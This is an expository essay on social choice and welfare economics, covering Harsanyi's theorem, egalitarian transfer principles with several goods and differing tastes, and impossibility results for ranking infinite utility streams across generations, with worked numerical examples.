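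Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't require the plain sum. It allows taking the square root of each person's utility, which gives the ex post criterion and its cautious evaluation of T. The theorem does exclude the compromise, because each person has the same chances in R and T, yet the compromise ranks T higher since only R leads to inequality.

Someone who prefers T to R can therefore reject the individual axiom without much difficulty. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and give a second theorem for cases in which the population can vary. Suppose Ann will exist only if a coin lands heads, and will then have utility 1. Bob will exist in any case, and there are two options for him:

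- 1 on heads and 7 on tails
- 9 on heads and 1 on tails

The second option is better for Bob, because it gives him the same chance of 1 and replaces the 7 with a 9, and it is equally good for Ann. The new axiom therefore ranks it higher, but a planner who maximises expected average utility chooses the first, which yields 4 rather than 3. An egalitarian might also prefer the first, because it makes Ann and Bob equal if both exist.

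No single axiom in this theorem requires R and T to be equally good, but together the axioms do. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, since the first option is worse for Bob and better for nobody. An egalitarian who thinks it matters when Bob is lucky, not just how likely he is to be lucky, still has the same reason as before to resist the argument.

### What the utilities measure

Sen and Weymark's response keeps all of Harsanyi's premises. They object that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not measure well-being, so a sum of them can still be strictly concave in well-being.

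Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is about words. Before decision theory, utilitarians could say that one life was better for a person than another, but "well-being" was not defined precisely enough to determine how much better. Several scales fitted their usage, and Harsanyi chose one, so he did not confuse von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with some other quantity they clearly had in mind. This is a good defence of calling his view utilitarianism, but it is less useful to a planner who has an independent measure, such as years of healthy life, and wants to know how to distribute it.

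Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, considers a second utility scale, described by Franz Alt in 1936, that measures how large an improvement is. With it, a person can say that one move between outcomes is a bigger improvement than another. A theorem by Charles Harvey implies that society should maximise a weighted sum of Alt's utilities if it regards two changes as equally large whenever everyone does. Hosoya proves that if Harsanyi's and Harvey's conditions both hold, the two scales must coincide for every person, under mild assumptions about the available outcomes.

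For example, suppose Alt's utilities are (9, 1) in one sure outcome and (4.9, 4.9) in another, and people rank lotteries by the expected square roots of these numbers. With equal weights, society prefers (9, 1) under Harvey's theorem, because the utilities sum to 10 rather than 9.8. Under Harsanyi's theorem it prefers (4.9, 4.9), because the square roots sum to 4.43 rather than 4. Society can't follow both rankings, even though neither outcome involves risk.

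Hosoya finds the coincidence of the scales so surprising that he concludes one of Harsanyi's axioms must be stronger than it looks. But Harvey's condition is also open to doubt, because a prioritarian would say that raising everyone from 1 to 2 improves the outcome more than raising everyone from 9 to 10, even if everyone considers the two changes equally large for themselves.

If people's attitudes to risk determine how concave W is, we get odd results when those attitudes differ. Suppose person 1 maximises the expected square root of well-being and person 2 maximises expected well-being. With weights of 1 and 1/4, W = √w1 + w2/4. This function ranks (8, 10) above (9, 9), by 5.33 to 5.25, but (1.5, 0.5) above (1, 1), by 1.35 to 1.25. So society favours person 2, who is risk-neutral, when both are well off, and person 1, who is risk-averse, when both are badly off. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016),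 in *Fair management of social risk*, point out more generally that such sums usually violate the transfer principle, and that even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, there is no obvious reason why it should limit society's aversion to inequality.

One way to keep inequality aversion under risk is for the planner to start by choosing a measure of well-being and a ranking of sure outcomes. The planner then replaces each possible outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same well-being. People's own attitudes to risk matter only at the last step, when the planner evaluates the prospect made up of these equal outcomes.

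For example, suppose that 9, 1 and 4.9 in R, S and T are levels of well-being, that both people maximise the expected square root of well-being, and that the planner ranks sure outcomes by the sum of −1/w. Then R, which gives (9, 1), is only as good as (1.8, 1.8). T is as good as (4, 4), because each person would accept 4 for sure in place of an even chance of 9 or 1. The planner therefore ranks S first, then T, then R. The planner agrees with both people about T, but is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

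Fleurbaey and Zuber require the social planner to respect unanimous preferences only when everyone always ends up equally well off. They also show that if the planner satisfies a stronger Pareto axiom, maximises expected utility, and ranks sure outcomes independently of people's attitudes to risk, then under mild further assumptions it must judge sure outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person alone.

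## Several goods and differing tastes

So far, the transfer principle has applied to transfers of utility. Governments instead redistribute goods such as food, housing and health care, and it would be convenient to judge equality by how much of each good people have, especially for anyone who doubts that utilities can be compared. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, proved that judging equality this way usually conflicts with the Pareto axiom when people have different tastes.

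A bundle lists the amount of each good a person has, and an allocation gives everyone a bundle. Suppose one person has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some. The **bundle transfer principle** holds that moving goods from the first person to the second does not make the allocation worse, provided the giver still has at least as much of everything afterwards. The principle needs neither prices nor utilities, and it does not apply when one person has more food and the other more fuel. Fleurbaey and Trannoy made it this narrow because an impossibility result is stronger when its assumptions are weaker.

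### When everyone has the same tastes

If everyone ranks bundles by √food + √fuel, the sum W of these numbers across people satisfies both strong Pareto and the bundle transfer principle. An extra unit of food adds more to W when it goes to someone with less food, and likewise for fuel.

Concavity alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose everyone's utility is √(food × fuel), which is concave. Person 1 has 4 units of food and 100 of fuel, and person 2 has 1 of each, so their utilities are 20 and 1. If person 1 gives person 2 one unit of each good, the utilities become 17.2 and 2, and their sum falls from 21 to 19.2. Person 1 loses a lot because food is worth more to someone with plenty of fuel. The utility function ln(food) + ln(fuel) represents the same tastes, but with it the sum of utilities rises from 5.99 to 7.08. The principle holds if an extra unit of any good is worth no more to someone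 who already has more of everything. Under that condition, much of the theory of Lorenz curves and transfers for a single good carries over to several.

### Two people going round in a circle

Now suppose tastes differ, with person 1 ranking bundles by 2 × food + fuel and person 2 by food + 2 × fuel. The scores in the table show only how each person ranks their own bundles, so we can't compare one person's scores with the other's.

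| Allocation | Person 1 (food, fuel) | Person 2 (food, fuel) | Person 1's score | Person 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | (18, 2) | (23, 11) | 38 | 45 |
| K | (20, 6) | (21, 7) | 46 | 35 |
| L | (12, 23) | (2, 17) | 47 | 36 |
| M | (8, 21) | (6, 19) | 37 | 44 |

1. In J, person 2 has more of both goods. Giving person 1 two units of food and four of fuel leads to K, so K is at least as good as J.
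2. Both people prefer L to K, so L is better.
3. In L, person 1 has more of both goods. Giving person 2 four units of food and two of fuel leads to M, so M is at least as good as L.
4. Both people prefer J to M, so J is better.

J would therefore have to be better than itself. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that such a circle exists whenever at least two people have different tastes, however many others there are. The problem arises even if the ranking doesn't compare every pair of allocations, and even if we compare only allocations that are close together.

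Giving one principle priority doesn't remove the circle either. Suppose we follow unanimous preferences wherever they exist and use bundle transfers only for the remaining comparisons. The people disagree about steps 1 and 3, so we still use transfers to rank those steps. If we use transfers first, we still need unanimous preferences for steps 2 and 4, because the total amounts of food and fuel change there.

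Anonymity also conflicts with Pareto optimality when we apply it to bundles. If a tea drinker has coffee and a coffee drinker has tea, both gain by swapping, but anonymity ranks the two allocations equally because it ignores who holds which bundle.

### Dividing a fixed stock

In the example, the total stock changes from 41 units of food and 13 of fuel in J to 14 and 40 in L. With two people, the conflict disappears if we only rank ways of dividing the same stock. Suppose person 2 has more of everything than person 1. Then person 2 has at least half of each good, and still does after a transfer to person 1. A later transfer could go the other way only if person 2 first ended up with at most half of each good and less than half of some. Person 2 would never agree to that change, so every transfer goes to person 1. Person 1 gains from each transfer and never loses in a unanimous step, so the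 two can't return to where they started.

With three or more people, the conflict comes back. Here is Fleurbaey and Trannoy's example with 100 units of each of two goods:

| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 30) | (13, 33) | (77, 37) |
| y | (11, 31) | (12, 32) | (77, 37) |
| z | (26, 16) | (20, 10) | (54, 74) |
| t | (24, 14) | (22, 12) | (54, 74) |
| r | (25, 15) | (22, 12) | (53, 73) |

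1. From x to y, person 2 gives person 1 one unit of each good.
2. From y to z, everyone gets a bundle they prefer.
3. From z to t, person 1 gives person 2 two units of each good.
4. From t to r, person 3 gives person 1 one unit of each good.
5. From r to x, everyone again gets a bundle they prefer.

In steps 1, 3 and 4, the giver has more of both goods than the receiver before and after the transfer. So y is at least as good as x, z is better than y, t is at least as good as z, r is at least as good as t, and x is better than r.

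Ordinary tastes can fit steps 2 and 5. For example, if a and b are the amounts of the two goods, person 1 could rank bundles by a + 9.5√b, person 2 by b − 665/a, and person 3 by 1.55a + b.

| | y | z | r | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 63.89 | 64.00 | 61.79 | 62.03 |
| Person 2 | −23.42 | −23.25 | −18.23 | −18.15 |
| Person 3 | 156.35 | 157.70 | 155.15 | 156.35 |

Each person's score is higher in z than in y, and higher in x than in r. The tastes are ordinary, since all three scores rise with both goods and extra units never become more valuable as a person gets more of them.

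The third person makes the circle possible because the total held by the other two is no longer fixed. Together they have (23, 63) in x and (46, 26) in z, and person 3's share makes up the difference. Person 2 can therefore have more than person 1 in one allocation and less in another without either of them being much worse off by their own preferences.

### Having more without being better off

It is tempting to blame the conflict on egalitarianism, but Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, traces it to an earlier step, the assumption that someone with more of everything is better off. Amartya Sen defended this assumption as a modest way to compare people without agreeing on how much each good matters. It fails even if we don't care about equality at all. Using the bundles in K and M:

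1. Person 2 with (21, 7) has more of both goods than person 1 with (20, 6), and so is better off.
2. Person 1 prefers (20, 6) to (8, 21), and so is better off with (20, 6).
3. Person 1 with (8, 21) has more of both goods than person 2 with (6, 19), and so is better off.
4. Person 2 prefers (6, 19) to (21, 7), and so is better off with (6, 19).

Fleurbaey's explanation is that the person with more may be far from their ideal mix of goods, while the person with less is close to theirs. In K, person 2 has (21, 7), which is a little more of everything than person 1 has. But it contains three times as much food as fuel, a mix that suits person 1 much better.

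Fleurbaey proves that the assumption is compatible with respect for all possible tastes only on a "thin" set of bundles, such as those with equal amounts of food and fuel. In a thin set, one of any two bundles always has at least as much of every good as the other. Restricting the assumption to such a set seems reasonable, since 15 units of each good is better than 12 of each whatever a person's tastes. But most comparisons between people then have to rely on bundles that neither of them has.

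### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove a more general result about functions that assign a number to a complete description of society. If such a function doesn't depend only on people's utilities and is continuous in the amount of some good, it must sometimes rank one situation above another that everyone prefers.

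One of their examples is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two legal systems give everyone the same utility, but punishments fit crimes only in the first. The function ranks the first higher.
2. Give everyone in the second system a little more of a good that they all want. Everyone now prefers the second system.
3. By continuity, a small enough addition raises the function by less than the difference in step 1. The function still ranks the first system higher, which violates weak Pareto.

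Step 3 needs continuity. Without it, someone could rank systems by total utility, consider whether punishments fit the crime only to break exact ties, and never violate weak Pareto. But anyone who believes in fair punishment is unlikely to find this exception comforting, because it gives fair punishment so little weight.

In a comment on this result, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept it for a single society with given utility functions, but point out that social choice theorists also take welfarism to require the same *W* whatever utility functions people have. A ranking could depend only on utilities within each society and still change from one society to another for reasons unrelated to utility. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply, but consider the point irrelevant to their purpose because principles like just punishment already give weight to things other than utility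 within a single society.

The theorem is a serious problem for someone who wants to reward merit or punish fairly even when this lowers everyone's utility, but not for someone who uses facts about goods and tastes only to decide how to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's. *Conundrums for nonconsequentialists* (Weymark 2017) compares the structure of several similar theorems, all of which concern a single set of preferences.

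Fleurbaey and Trannoy's result, by contrast, requires neither continuity nor a numerical function. As the case of identical tastes showed, the bundle transfer principle can be consistent with utilities. It conflicts with the Pareto axiom only because people disagree about which bundles are better.

### Ranking by equivalent resources

One option is to keep the Pareto axiom and express equality differently. Fleurbaey and Trannoy use a method that Fleurbaey and François Maniquet proposed earlier. We first fix the proportions of a reference stock, say equal amounts of food and fuel. A division of that stock counts as fair if it is Pareto-optimal and nobody has more of one good than someone else without having less of another. The value of any allocation is then the size of the largest reference stock that we could divide fairly without making anyone better off than they are in that allocation.

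For J, this is 21.3 units of each good. If person 1 got 19 units of food, and person 2 got the remaining 2.3 and all the fuel, their scores would be 38 and 45, as in J. The values of K, L and M are 21.2, 21.7 and 20.8, so the ranking is L, J, K, M. It agrees with both unanimous preferences, since L is above K and J is above M. But both transfers, from J to K and from L to M, lead to a lower-ranked outcome.

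This is the main drawback of the method. Fleurbaey and Trannoy acknowledge that it weakens the link between the value of an allocation and whether one person has more than another. Equality still matters, since the method always ranks fair divisions of the reference stock above other divisions of it. But it may count a transfer from someone with more of everything as a change for the worse. The method also violates Pareto indifference, because it breaks ties by counting the pairs in which one person has more of everything than the other.

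Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe a related ranking that measures each person's situation separately. They ask what fraction of society's total stock a person would find exactly as good as their own bundle, and apply leximin to these fractions. Suppose the stock contains equal amounts of food and fuel, and express each fraction as a number of units of each good:

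| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | 12.7 | 15 |
| K | 15.3 | 11.7 |
| L | 15.7 | 12 |
| M | 12.3 | 14.7 |

In K, person 2 has more food and more fuel than person 1 but is worse off on this measure. Leximin rejects the transfer from J to K because it takes from the person who ends up worst off. It accepts the transfer from L to M, and its full ranking, from best to worst, is J, M, L, K.

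If the stock contained three times as much food as fuel, the ranking would be L, K, J, M. Leximin would then accept the transfer from J to K and reject the one from L to M. No consistent ranking that respects unanimous preferences can accept both, and here the composition of the stock determines which is rejected. This dependence seems defensible if food really is plentiful, because a taste for plentiful goods is easy to satisfy. It is harder to accept when the composition is an accident, such as the result of one good harvest.

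The ranking also gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet find this hard to avoid when there are several goods and we respect people's preferences, because even a minimal aversion to inequality then leads to absolute priority unless we use much more information. The earlier example of √(food × fuel) suggests why. Utilities there are also equivalent amounts of both goods, and the giver lost 2.8 units while the recipient gained 1. With more fuel, the giver's loss could be as large as we like. A planner who discounts the gains of the better-off only mildly will reject some such transfers, even between people with identical tastes, while leximin accepts them all. Fleurbaey and Maniquet argue that absolute priority needn't be radical, because much depends on how we identify the worst-off. They think even free-market libertarians could find a version that expresses their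 views.

Finally, rankings of this kind depend on how people rank bundles that they don't have in either of the allocations we are comparing. Arrow's theorem excludes that information, as does the argument for welfarism at the start. Kaplow and Shavell find this independence condition compelling, but Fleurbaey thinks that fairness sometimes requires the extra information. If one person is worse off than they would be with an equal share of the stock, and another is better off than with an equal share, that seems relevant to who has the stronger claim.

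### Accepting fewer transfers

Another solution is to approve a bundle transfer only when the giver is clearly better off than the recipient. *Efficiency versus Equality* (2011), a chapter of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's book, deals with how to define equality of resources so that it is compatible with efficiency. There are at least three ways to restrict transfers.

- **Equal shares.** The giver must still have more than an equal share of every good after the transfer, and the recipient less. In the three-person example, an equal share is 33.3 units of each good, so only the transfer from t to r counts, and the circle is broken.
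- **Equal tastes.** The two people must rank bundles in the same way. This excludes every transfer in both examples.
- **Separate indifference curves.** An indifference curve connects the bundles that a person finds equally good. The giver's curve must lie entirely above the recipient's, even after the transfer. In K the curves cross, because each person finds their own bundle exactly as good as 19 units of food and 8 of fuel. So we can't say that person 2 is better off, and the transfer from J to K doesn't count.

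These versions leave out many cases that trouble egalitarians. The equal-shares version does not apply to a transfer between two people who are both poor, like the one from x to y, and the equal-tastes version excludes any two people whose tastes differ even slightly, even if one has a hundred times as much of everything. The last version handles such extreme cases well, and its exclusions are easier to justify because it drops a transfer only when the two people's own preferences leave it unclear who is better off.

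### Judging everyone by one ranking of bundles

A planner can also keep a transfer principle and give up the Pareto axiom. *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* (Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe, 2006) derives the planner's measure of well-being from the social ranking itself. One bundle is better than another if society would rather give everyone the first than the second. The paper's **consistent transfer principle** requires W to fall whenever goods move from one person to another who was already at least as well off by this measure.

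Suppose W increases with every good, is anonymous, and is a smooth sum across people. Bosmans and colleagues prove that, if all goods are transferable, W must be the sum across people of φ(p₁ × food + p₂ × fuel), with fixed positive weights p₁ and p₂ and a strictly increasing, strictly concave φ. Take two people with different bundles that are equally good by the planner's measure. A small transfer of food in either direction must lower W, since the recipient was not worse off than the giver. So a little extra food must be worth the same to both, even if one has much more food. The rest of the proof shows that food and fuel must exchange at the same rate for every bundle, which makes the weights fixed.

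If the weights are 1 and φ is the square root, the values of J, K, L and M are 10.30, 10.39, 10.27 and 10.39, with K slightly ahead of M. This planner accepts both transfers but ranks K above L and M above J, although both people prefer L to K and J to M.

| Ranking | From best to worst | Accepts J to K | Accepts L to M | Respects unanimous preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reference stock, equal amounts | L, J, K, M | No | No | Yes |
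| Leximin, stock with equal amounts | J, M, L, K | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin, stock with three times as much food | L, K, J, M | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum of √(food + fuel) | K, M, J, L | Yes | Yes | No |

Fixed weights also make the planner indifferent to how mixed people's bundles are. If one person has (1, 3) and another has (3, 1), a planner who weights the goods equally is indifferent between that and giving both (2, 2). The theorem allows attributes that can't be transferred, such as health, to enter φ through a separate term. If income is the only transferable good, that term is a fixed sum of money. If good health is worth $5,000 a year to someone who earns $10,000, it must be worth the same to someone who earns a million.

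Overruling tastes is easier to defend for particular goods than for all of them. The economist James Tobin used the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that access to goods like health care, housing and education should not depend on income. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think that comparing bundles directly is still useful if we lack reliable information about preferences, or if we have it but consider it wrong to use. Their example of the first case is postgraduate education, because many countries have no market that would reveal how much people value it compared with other goods. Their example of the second is the black market for kidneys in some developing countries. Prices there indicate how willing poor people are to sell a kidney and how much rich people will pay for one, but few of us would want a welfare analysis to rely on that.

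A planner who ignores preferences about kidneys may forbid a sale that both the buyer and the seller want, so the Pareto axiom no longer holds for everything people care about. Some sellers would still want to sell if incomes were more equal, and for those who sell because they are poor, a ban by itself leaves the poverty in place. Even with a few goods removed from the scope of the Pareto axiom, combining it with the bundle transfer principle still produces a cyclic ranking if people differ in their tastes for two or more of the remaining goods.

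## Infinitely many generations

Storing radioactive waste and burning fossil fuels affect people who will live thousands of years from now. Nobody knows which generation will be the last, so economists often assume that the generations never end. They describe each policy by a **utility stream**, an endless list (u1, u2, u3, ...) with one utility for each generation. Suppose that outcomes are certain and utilities are comparable. With finitely many people, the sum of the square roots of their utilities satisfies strong Pareto, strict concavity and anonymity. With an endless list of generations, no welfare function satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity, even without strict concavity.

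### Sums and discounted sums

If every generation has utility 4, the sum of square roots is 2 + 2 + 2 + ..., which has no finite value. The sum is also infinite if every generation has 9, so it can't rank the second stream above the first, even though the second is better for everyone. The long-run average of the square roots can, since it is 3 instead of 2. But the average is still 2 if the first million generations have 9 and all later ones have 4, so it violates strong Pareto.

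The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies generation 2's term by a factor δ between 0 and 1, generation 3's by δ², and so on. The total is then finite as long as utilities have an upper limit. The discounted sum of square roots is strictly concave and satisfies strong Pareto, but it violates anonymity.

Without anonymity, a concave W need not favour equality, as shown earlier. Suppose W is a weighted sum of the square roots of utilities, and one generation has utility 9 and weight 1, while a later one has utility 4 and weight 0.25. Together they add 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.50 to W. Moving one unit of utility to the later generation lowers this to 3.39. A small transfer raises W only if the earlier generation has more than 16 times as much utility as the later one. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the weight falls to 0.25 after about 139 years.

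Now compare two policies:

- Spend: (9, 4, 4, 4, ...)
- Invest: (4, 5, 5, 5, ...)

Invest takes five units from the first generation and gives every later generation one more unit, forever. If generations are 25 years apart and the discount rate is 1% a year, the discounted sum of square roots is still higher for Spend, because the first generation's loss counts as 1 and all the later gains together count as 0.84. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) recall in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* that the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later generations' utility "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

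### Pareto, anonymity and continuity

Suppose utility alternates between 0 and 1 across generations, giving (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and generation 1's utility then rises to 1. Strong Pareto ranks the new stream higher. But both streams contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so rearranging the generations can turn one into the other. An anonymity axiom that covers every rearrangement would rank the two streams equally, which contradicts strong Pareto. Economists usually require only **finite anonymity**, under which rearranging finitely many generations doesn't change a stream's ranking.

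Even this weaker axiom conflicts with strong Pareto if the ranking must also be complete, transitive and continuous. This result goes back to Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), which is separate from his coin-toss argument. Continuity here means that if a sequence of streams, all at least as good as Y, approaches X, then X is at least as good as Y. The streams approach X if the largest difference for any generation shrinks to zero. Here is a short way to see the conflict:

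1. In stream X, generation 1 has 0, and the later generations' utilities include every fraction between 0 and 1. Stream Y is the same except that generation 1 has 1. By strong Pareto, Y is better.
2. Some generations in Y have 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Rearrange their utilities and generation 1's so that generation 1 has 0.25 and the other three have 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By finite anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as Y.
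3. The new stream differs from X by only 0.25 for each of these four generations, and not at all for the rest. If we use a hundred steps instead of four, no generation differs by more than 0.01.
4. So streams exactly as good as Y come as close to X as we like. By continuity, X is at least as good as Y, which contradicts step 1.

A finite population can't contain every fraction, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Continuity is also a stronger assumption here than for finite populations. In step 3, the differences from X always add up to 1, however small each one is, so anyone who cares about the total can reasonably deny that these streams become nearly as bad as X.

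### No numerical function

Giving up continuity doesn't save the welfare function. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued W satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if each generation can have only two utility levels. The idea is similar to the proof that no function represents leximin:

1. Assign a different fraction between 0 and 1 to each generation, using every fraction. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream in which generations with fractions below r have utility 1 and the others have 0.
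2. Raise one of the 0s in S(r) to 1. By strong Pareto, W rises, which leaves a gap between the old value and the new one.
3. Take a larger number s. Infinitely many generations have fractions between r and s, and all of them have 1 in S(s) and 0 in S(r). By finite anonymity, we can move the extra 1 from step 2 to one of these generations without changing W. S(s) is then better than the result by strong Pareto.
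4. The gaps for different values of r therefore don't overlap, which is impossible for the same reason as in the leximin proof.

*On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) extends the result to a Pareto axiom that does not require social welfare to rise when only finitely many generations gain.

### Adding the transfer principle

The transfer principle also creates a conflict, even without anonymity. In *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007) start with the stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), whose total is 2. If the first two generations share their utility equally, each has 0.75. If the first four do, each has 0.47, and if the first hundred do, each has 0.02. Under the transfer principle, none of these streams is worse than the original. They approach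 the stream in which everyone has 0, so by continuity that stream is not worse either. But every generation has less in it than in the original, so weak Pareto ranks it as worse. Therefore, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies weak Pareto, continuity and the transfer principle.

The strict transfer principle, under which every transfer that narrows a gap is an improvement, conflicts with continuity even without a Pareto axiom. Hara and colleagues prove this for any ranking without cycles. Alcantud, in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, adapts their argument to a milder principle that applies only when the poorer generation gains more than the richer one loses. Start with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Changing the first two utilities to 2/3 and 2/3 is an improvement, and changing the result to (4/9, 8/9, 4/9, 8/9, 0, 1, ...) is another.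 Each further step is also an improvement, but the streams converge to the one we started with.

Alcantud also shows that, even without continuity, no real-valued W can both rise with every such transfer and never fall when nobody loses if the possible utilities include four equally spaced levels, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The result doesn't assume anonymity, so it covers discounted sums and every other way of weighting the generations. W can be strictly concave over infinitely many generations, but it can't have the strict preference for equality that strict concavity implies in a finite, anonymous society.

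### Rankings without numbers

*Ordering Infinite Utility Streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2005) keeps strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and gives up continuity and numerical values. One such ranking counts a stream as better than another if, for some n, its first n generations have a higher sum of square roots and no later generation is worse off. Invest is then better than Spend, because its first six generations have a sum of 13.18 instead of 13 and every later generation is better off. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and the strict transfer principle. Bossert and colleagues study a version that compares the first n generations by leximin.

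Such rankings are incomplete. For example, neither version ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). A general theorem about orderings guarantees that the missing comparisons can be filled in consistently, but it gives no method for doing so. Luc Lauwers and William Zame later proved that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice or something similar. A planner can't use a ranking that nobody can describe, so the incomplete version is more useful, even though it leaves some pairs unranked.

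A complete ranking can be explicit if we give up anonymity. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) describe one for utilities that are whole numbers from 1 upwards. It satisfies strong Pareto and the strict transfer principle, but uses dates to break ties. For example, it ranks (2, 1, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) because its first criterion is whether generation 1 is at the lowest level. They also show that if utilities can be any negative whole number, a complete ranking again depends on non-constructive methods if it satisfies the strict transfer principle and never ranks a stream lower when some utilities rise and none fall.

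*Evaluating the Infinite* takes a different approach and uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes.

This 2025 paper keeps strong Pareto and finite anonymity but allows a stream's value to change when infinitely many generations are rearranged. One way to construct this value uses the stream's running totals. With square roots, these are 3, 5, 7, ... for Spend and 2, 4.24, 6.47, ... for Invest. Invest is ahead from the sixth generation on, so its infinite total is larger. Because each running total is a concave function, W is concave too. But the running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) are larger than those of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) at every odd position and equal to them at every even one. The standard construction of the hyperreals requires treating either the odd or the even positions as decisive, and the generations' welfare does not determine which.

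### Weaker Pareto axioms

A planner who wants real numbers and finite anonymity has to weaken strong Pareto. The table shows when a suitable W exists.

| W must rise if nobody loses and | Sets of utility levels that allow a real-valued W with finite anonymity |
|---|---|
| at least one generation gains | None with two or more levels |
| infinitely many generations gain | None with two or more levels |
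| the gainers' share of the first n generations approaches 100% as n grows | Finite sets only |
| all but finitely many generations gain | Sets that contain no copy of the integers |
| every generation gains | Sets that contain no copy of the integers |
| every generation gains at least some fixed amount | Any bounded set |

Dubey and colleagues proved the result in the third row. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) proved the fourth in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. A copy of the integers is a sequence of levels with no lowest and no highest member. The numbers between 0 and 1 contain such a sequence (..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ...), but the whole numbers from 1 upwards don't. When the levels are those whole numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi's W works much like leximin. It ranks the stream with fewer generations at level 1 higher. If two streams tie, it compares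 them at level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that contains infinitely many generations. Whether such a W exists can depend on whether we measure lives in whole years or on a continuous scale, which seems a poor basis for an ethical conclusion.

For the last row, W can be the lowest utility, or the level that utilities approach if there is no lowest. This W is concave and anonymous, but it ties Spend with Invest at 4. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies the long-run average, along with axioms of finite anonymity, continuity and a Pareto condition like the one in the last row. If W is instead the long-run average of the square roots of utilities, it is concave and ranks Invest above Spend. It also ranks (5, 5, 5, 5, ...) above (9, 1, 9, 1, ...), by 2.24 to 2. But a transfer between only two generations leaves it unchanged.

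### Discounting by rank

We can also discount generations by how well off they are instead of when they live. Rank discounting lists the generations from worst-off to best-off and gives them weights of 1, δ, δ² and so on. If infinitely many generations are worse off than a given generation, that generation never gets a place in the list, so its advantage doesn't affect W. In Spend, the first generation's utility above 4 therefore doesn't count, and Invest is better for every δ. Rank discounting extends generalised Gini functions to infinitely many generations. It is concave if the function applied to each utility is concave, and it satisfies the transfer principle, though not strictly.

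Asheim and Zuber (2012), in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, show that as δ approaches zero, rank discounting leads to a complete version of leximin that is unaffected by any rearrangement of the generations. This relation violates strong Pareto when the only generations that gain already have infinitely many others below them. It seems to me the best option for someone who wants W to favour equality, especially if utilities rise over time, because few generations are then in that position.

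Like other Gini functions, though, rank discounting isn't separable. Suppose two generations can have utilities (1, 8) or (2, 5), and everyone after them has 10. With δ = 1/2 and no further discount on utility, W is 10 for the first option and 9.5 for the second. If we also count an earlier generation with utility 4, the values become 7.5 and 7.75, so the ranking reverses.

**Stationarity** rules out such reversals when two streams share the same first generation, by requiring their ranking to stay the same after we drop that generation. Geir Asheim, Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra proved in 2021 that no real-valued W that never falls when nobody loses can satisfy stationarity, finite anonymity, a mild Pareto condition and a limited form of continuity. They conjectured that this would hold even without continuity. In *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions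 satisfying restricted dominance*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026) disprove the conjecture with a function for utilities between 0 and 1. It counts the generations below 1/2, then breaks ties by counting those below 1/3, then 2/3, and so on through all the fractions, with fewer always better. Rearranging the generations doesn't change its value.

But this function can fall when a distribution becomes more equal. In (0.49, 0.5, 1, 1, ...), one generation is below 1/2. Moving 0.005 from the second generation to the first gives (0.495, 0.495, 1, 1, ...), where two are below 1/2, so W falls. The function therefore violates the transfer principle and isn't even quasi-concave.

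### A population that will end

All the conflicts above rest on the assumption that the generations never end. Stern and co-authors (2018) report that Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, the argument that no satisfactory ranking of endless streams treats everyone equally. They instead derive a utilitarian objective for a population whose size is uncertain and has no fixed upper limit.

For example, suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. The population will then almost certainly be finite, and we can take the expected sum of square roots over everyone who ever lives. Later generations get less weight only because they are less likely to exist. With generations 25 years apart, the later gains from Invest count 9.3 times as much as the first generation's loss, so Invest is clearly better.

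If a later generation has only a 25% chance of existing, moving one unit to it from a generation with 9 still lowers W from 3.50 to 3.39, as in the first example, but now because there is a 75% chance that nobody will be there to receive the unit. This approach treats everyone who exists equally and keeps W concave, but it makes every choice between generations a choice under risk. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies again to a planner who adds square roots of utility.
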